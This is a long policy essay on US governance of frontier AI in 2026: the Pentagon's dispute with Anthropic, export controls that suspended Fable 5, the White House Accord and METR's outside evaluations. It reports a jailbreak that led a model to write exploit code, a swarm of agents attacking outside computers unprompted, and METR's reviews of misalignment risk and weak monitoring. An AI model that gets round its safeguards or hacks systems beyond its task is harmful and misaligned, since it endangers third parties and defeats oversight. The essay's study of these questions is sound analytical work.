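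The courts disagree about the definition of a supply chain risk mostly because they were applying different statutes, and Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive. They do conflict on retaliation, where Lin has the stronger argument. Michael's complaint about the press is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that Anthropic's public statements played no part. The incidents Katsas cited are also weaker evidence than they sound. The refusals the government stressed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

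The majority's best point is that a buyer can't find a model's trained dispositions by reading its code, and that tests may miss a refusal that appears only in combat. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning would let the Pentagon designate any of them a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send unprotected staff into a war zone is now a supply chain risk too.

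Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not ruled by then (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the dissent and the conflict with California improve the odds. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts but can sell to other agencies.

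### Who should decide?

The argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials should have authority over military policy. Voters choose and can remove the president and Congress, who command and fund the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations their products may serve, military policy would depend on the consciences of executives, some of them less scrupulous than he is. One might refuse to help defend an ally in order to protect sales in China. Ukraine's army faces this risk in wartime because it depends on Musk for Starlink coverage.

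Soldiers also need to know in advance that a system will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement that is unworkable for missile defence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses. If officials misuse the technology, courts and Congress are responsible for stopping them.

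The argument for Anthropic begins with a company's ordinary freedom not to sell. A company that declines a job doesn't prevent the government from doing it with another company's product. The maker also knows how its product fails, and if it thinks the product is unsafe for some purpose, it ought to say so before anyone relies on it.

"Lawful" is also a weak standard where the legislature has set no limits. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Government agencies have bought data on Americans' movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a bill to stop this passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but not the Senate. AI could combine such data into a profile of almost everyone. The executive branch also decides, often in secret, what it thinks the law allows. The NSA collected records of Americans' phone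 calls in bulk for years before a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised it. Congress is part of elected government, so when it has said nothing about a new power, it is hard to claim that voters have approved it.

These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon's argument is strong against a supplier that hides a restriction or interferes during an operation, but weak against one that states its terms before the contract is signed. Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. If Hegseth had accepted, the government would have kept its authority over defence and Anthropic would have kept its freedom to refuse. The harder case would be a lawful and important use that every capable supplier refused, because the companies would then in effect hold a veto. Congress should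 decide whether to override it.

### Can a contract do the work of a law?

Anthropic's restrictions gave it much less control than Hegseth implied when he spoke of a "veto". The company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. It would probably learn of a breach only through a leak or from a contractor, and could then sue or end the contract. The Americans whom the surveillance clause was meant to protect had no part in the contract. Anthropic could have bargained the clause away without asking them, as it did with most of its other restrictions.

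The Pentagon's preferred clause, "any lawful use", is no better for the public. It adds nothing to the duties the Pentagon already has, and it gives the supplier no grounds to object to uses the law doesn't address. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safety layer is a real constraint without the full contract and evidence of how the layer works in practice.

The lawsuits did more for accountability than the contracts did. The government filed its record of the California designation on the public docket, including months of emails between Amodei and Michael. It also had to defend its claims before a judge, and it abandoned the most alarming one. But the public learned this only because the parties failed to agree. If they had signed the deal that Michael thought was close, the compromise would probably have stayed private.

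Congress could settle the two disputed uses for every supplier by statute. If it banned them, the Pentagon could not get around one company's refusal by hiring a competitor. If it expressly allowed them, a company could still decline the work, but could no longer say that it was filling a gap in the law. Congress could also require the Pentagon to publish its usage terms, or show classified ones to a committee, and let an inspector general examine the records that suppliers cannot see. It could amend the 2018 Act to make Henderson's reading of it explicit. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. That bill would help Congress learn about failures, but would not settle who sets the limits.

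New reporting duties would achieve little unless Congress used the information. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for it.

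## Government control without a statute: the US intervention in model releases of June 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the government could use a model it had bought. In June 2026 the Trump administration went further and began to influence when developers could release new models to everyone else, although Congress had passed no law authorizing it to do so. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI had held back another at the White House's request.

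### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting top AI executives. An earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump worried that this would stifle innovation, and the final order allows 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

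The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no timetable for public release.

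The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can't treat that part of the order as a source of licensing power, but the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws. It creates no rights that a company could enforce in court if the voluntary arrangement became compulsory.

### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

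At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the jailbreak only orally.

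David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

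Some people suspected other motives for the order. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth's public celebration of the order encouraged the second theory. But the original report came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to harm it.

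On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. As Spencer Fane points out, he gave no criteria for doing so, and the terms applied only to Anthropic.

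### How export law can reach an online model

The Commerce Department has not published the legal basis for its order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on its regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These cover goods and also "technology", which means information needed to develop or use controlled items. If a company gives such information to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

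The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is less clear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. A model's weights are the easiest part to classify as technology, but people who use Claude online never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

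The department could instead argue that the model's answers are exports, since instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

The broadest theory is that using the model from abroad counts as an export. US export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of online software. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to some remote use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. Rozenshtein still finds the order more legally plausible than the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

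A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for asking a court to overturn an agency's decision. The company can appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal. It can also argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company that ignores the order while waiting for a ruling risks criminal penalties.

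Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued in federal court on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little to undo, but an order this short can do a lot of damage before a judge considers whether it was lawful.

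### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the launch. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that the model would go to 20 partners at first.

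OpenAI's public announcement on 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was vaguer. It described a preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Telling officials who the customers are concedes much less than letting officials choose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer.

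According to Fortune (2026), the company called its restrictions voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

The centre, a left-leaning think tank, sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who says OpenAI was already cooperating before that action. Both accounts are probably right. OpenAI may have begun cooperating willingly, but after 12 June it knew it might face similar action if it refused. Developers now had good reason to seek permission before a major release, even though the government had published no procedure for obtaining it.

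### The secret framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the beginning of August. On 4 August it briefed selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials told the companies that the administration would not publish the framework but would promote it at a public event, according to Semafor.

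Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from leaked contents that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Various officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know who could become a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify.

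The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. The government is therefore reviewing the releases that are easiest to reverse. The exclusion matters less while the best open models remain some months behind the best closed ones, but open models will reach the closed models' current capabilities after that delay.

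Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records under freedom of information law. After three weeks without receiving any documents, it went to court on 1 September. It pointed out that the executive order classifies only the framework's tests, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to do well on them, and an adversary could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not apply to rules about who conducts a review or what happens when the 30 days run out.

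### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluated frontier models before release, by agreement with their developers. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the dispute and found both "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department acted because of a supposed weakness in safeguards that its own experts considered strong.

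The executive order does not mention CAISI. It gives the main decisions to the NSA and a consultative role to the Commerce Department. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. Before then, CAISI's reports had given the public an account of new models that did not come from the companies selling them.

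CAISI also needs more resources. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it offer competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. Anthropic has promised staff and a "significant compute allocation" to help the government test models. That help would be useful, but a tester that depends on a company's computers is poorly placed to challenge that company.

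Other agencies are short of people too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the new tests, had lost a third of its staff, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center.

### Is the government accountable for its decisions?

The five questions apply to governments as well as companies, and the administration does badly on most of them. The NSA's director formally decides which models are covered, but Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted, and two White House offices dealt with OpenAI. Sacks reportedly influenced the executive order after leaving his White House post. A company that wanted to contest a decision might struggle to find out who made it.

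Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice, and its customers and US allies got none. Even well-placed members of Congress were poorly informed. On 3 August five senators, including Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask what standards the administration was applying, which legal powers it intended to use and how a company could seek reconsideration.

Outsiders cannot check the government's judgement while the tests are classified, the framework is secret and CAISI is silent. Congress could stop the practice by passing a law, but courts have only limited power to review export controls.

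The government does best on the fifth question, because the president is accountable to voters and AI executives are not. But voters cannot judge decisions if they don't know the criteria, and the foreign users who lost access have no vote. The administration made Anthropic explain itself and face serious consequences, which voluntary promises rarely achieve. However, Grant and Keohane's account of accountability requires judging the company against a standard that both sides recognise, and the administration did not do this.

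### The case against licensing

Some critics oppose any restriction on releases. Sacks supported the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that abandoning a pro-innovation policy would put America's lead in AI at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). An article in Lawfare argues that restrictions on American models help Chinese competitors. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so they are a poor guide to the whole market, but they are also the customers most likely to leave if an American model is suddenly withdrawn.

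Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic can assign staff to work with government testers and absorb a delay of several weeks that might ruin a start-up. The present system also favors the companies that officials invited on 4 August, whatever their size, because the others don't know the rules. Trusted partners may get a powerful tool before their competitors do.

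Political misuse is a more serious danger. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But a federal judge has found that this administration punished Anthropic for its speech, and the system's secrecy would greatly help officials who wanted to abuse it. The worry extends beyond the left. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

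Published criteria and a right of appeal would deal with much of the danger of misuse, and covering only the largest developers would spare most start-ups. Regulators would still have trouble measuring the risks. Aviation regulators know fairly well what makes an aircraft unsafe, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, notes that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. A licence that depended on such measurements would leave much to officials' discretion, however carefully Congress wrote the law.

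### What a statute could add

OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government much more power. ARI's proposal would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. The government would set minimum safety standards for these developers, and examiners would check that they complied. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

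| | Practice since June 2026 | OpenAI's proposal | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes for Anthropic | A fixed deadline for completing tests | Published standards, with conditions for halting work set in advance |
| Testing | Voluntary, using classified tests | Compulsory, by CAISI | Compulsory, by government examiners at first |
| Power to stop a release | Export controls | None | Emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
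| Publication | None required | Test findings and the developer's response | Safety frameworks and test results |
| Appeal | Mainly within the Commerce Department | No procedure specified | Court review and ordinary appeals |

OpenAI's proposal would give the public more information than it has now, but it would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan also warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, California would lose working rules and have nothing effective to replace them. ARI would let states keep stricter rules.

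Two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic had proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed tests. Its complaint in June was therefore about the lack of a fair process, not about the government having such a power.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on safety, require independent verification and protect whistleblowers. It would also override state frontier AI safety laws for three years. In the Senate, opponents blocked a frontier AI bill on 29 September.

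Under ARI's procedure, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 at once, but within 72 hours it would have had to ask a court for an extension and then produce substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government might well have lost, since much weaker models could apparently do the same things. In the actual dispute, the public went without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and the government never had to prove its case.

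A new procedure would protect companies only if officials had to use it. Unless Congress limited the Commerce Department's export powers, the department could bypass the new law by sending another letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whatever legal power the government uses.

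## Self-regulation: the White House Accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The administration had spent the summer restricting new models under unpublished rules. The Accord instead asks companies to regulate themselves, with the government's endorsement, and relies heavily on outside evaluators. Anthropic had already given one access, so there is some evidence of what evaluators can achieve.

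### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Second, an internal team checks whether this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

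The first layer also requires companies to ensure their models do not hack into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this wording to incidents that three signatories had disclosed.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement announcing them.

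| Layer | Deadline | What each company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Whether it can overrule managers |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | Who it is, what it sees and whether it can publish |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

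These dates make the promises easier to check, since journalists can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The Accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) noted. The auditors' findings go only to the board committee, which has no duty to pass them to Congress, a regulator or the public. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who pressed him too hard.

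Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, so this alone would not make the AI audits worthless. But companies don't write the accounting standards, and after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors. The Accord's signatories, however, will meet regularly to set the standards for their own audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

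The Accord might still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for deceptive practices, and it has used that power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. The Commission would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the Accord uses, but it could much more easily prove that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

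### Is a moral obligation enough?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Zuckerberg said it was significant that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to audits, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety.

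Huang's argument works for harms that customers notice. A bank will stop using a model that leaks its data. It may care less if the same model breaks into a stranger's computer, and the stranger isn't a customer who can take their business elsewhere.

A better argument for the Accord is that it covers models during training, when a developer may already be using them internally, whereas the government's framework covers models approaching release. Six competitors accepted the same basic structure in a single day, which Congress could not have matched. The text also says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and legislators would find it easier to write a law about audits after seeing some.

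Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks of AI, according to NDTV Profit. House Speaker Mike Johnson, an ally of the president, described the Accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's comparison of the Accord to a constitution is weak because nobody has the power to enforce the Accord, whereas courts and legislatures can hold rulers to a constitution.

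An internal safety team also needs managers who will listen. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord tells companies to "empower" the internal team but gives the team no right to stop anything.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

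Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. Its work at Anthropic is the best-documented example of outside evaluation. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of several of them.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) doubted the value of surveys on the subject, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work. METR wrote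 the updated version to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so a reviewer can have some influence on a company's analysis without formal power.

The next review, in October, covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

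Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their assessment is much less reassuring than a verdict of "low risk" alone, because the low risk depended mostly on limited capabilities and Anthropic's models were becoming more capable very quickly.

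### How fast was Anthropic moving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much better access. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

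METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

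That figure depends a good deal on method. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, a possibility it had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May. Human researchers still led the work, though, and used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight.

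The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July. The company's latest public estimate of how much AI speeds up its development was 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. Outsiders could not have worked this out from public information.

Those models also show how quickly a review can go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but by the time it was published on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two newer ones.

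### What Anthropic told the public

METR also thought the July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. The public version of the August report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the overall figure did exceed two. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one important indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the wording gave readers a misleading impression, and they learned this only because METR had seen both versions.

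According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis.

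Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on this evidence but not what the evidence was, and it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. For example, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

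Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give rivals a "roadmap" and make the risks worse. This is a good reason to keep the evidence off the internet, but not to withhold it from a second evaluator or a government agency that could protect it. The Accord does not require anyone to show it to either.

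### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, while METR was still working on its assessment, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, so progress could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their models. Amodei was also alarmed by the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers without being asked to.

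Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to its employees' access. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The embedded evaluators came first because nobody could trust a promise to slow down without a way to verify it.

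Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman called it "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

In private, however, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. By mid-October Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's findings. Six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. This arrangement is separate from the one that produced the November assessment.

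Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

Even METR cannot see customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged documents. The exclusion of privileged documents could matter a great deal after an accident, because companies often have their lawyers direct internal investigations, which can make the findings privileged.

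### Can METR check Anthropic?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators station inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this comparison is misleading because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence, and thinks many of its staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

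METR's funding has attracted criticism too. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim, which it did not verify, that some of METR's money comes from foundations linked to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose own foundation holds Anthropic shares. METR says it refuses funding from AI developers.

METR's reviews are better evidence about its independence than its donors or its office. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called the company's risk report far from adequate or revealed the gap between the public and private versions. But the finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled may have helped the company, which would sell shares to the public two weeks later.

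Gyges is right about authority. Bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot take away, including the power to order it to stop an unsafe practice. Much of what they write is confidential, like much of METR's evidence. The public can tolerate that secrecy in banking because the people who read the confidential reports can act on them. If METR's staff discovered that a training run was dangerous, they could warn managers and later publish a redacted account, but they could not stop the run.

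Outside evaluators still have some influence because they can publish their findings. Anthropic wants customers and recruits to see it as the careful developer, so a damning report would hurt it badly, and expelling METR would look almost as bad. A company with less of a reputation to protect could ignore both risks. An evaluator that wants to keep its access also has a reason to soften its criticism, even if METR has so far resisted doing so.

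An evaluator without a right to publish can still help a company find its own mistakes, as SecureBio may do. But if the company suppresses unfavourable reviews, the public sees only the favourable ones and cannot tell how many are missing. Even an evaluator with full publication rights cannot be sure that the company has shown it everything important, unless someone can punish concealment.

### The pauses

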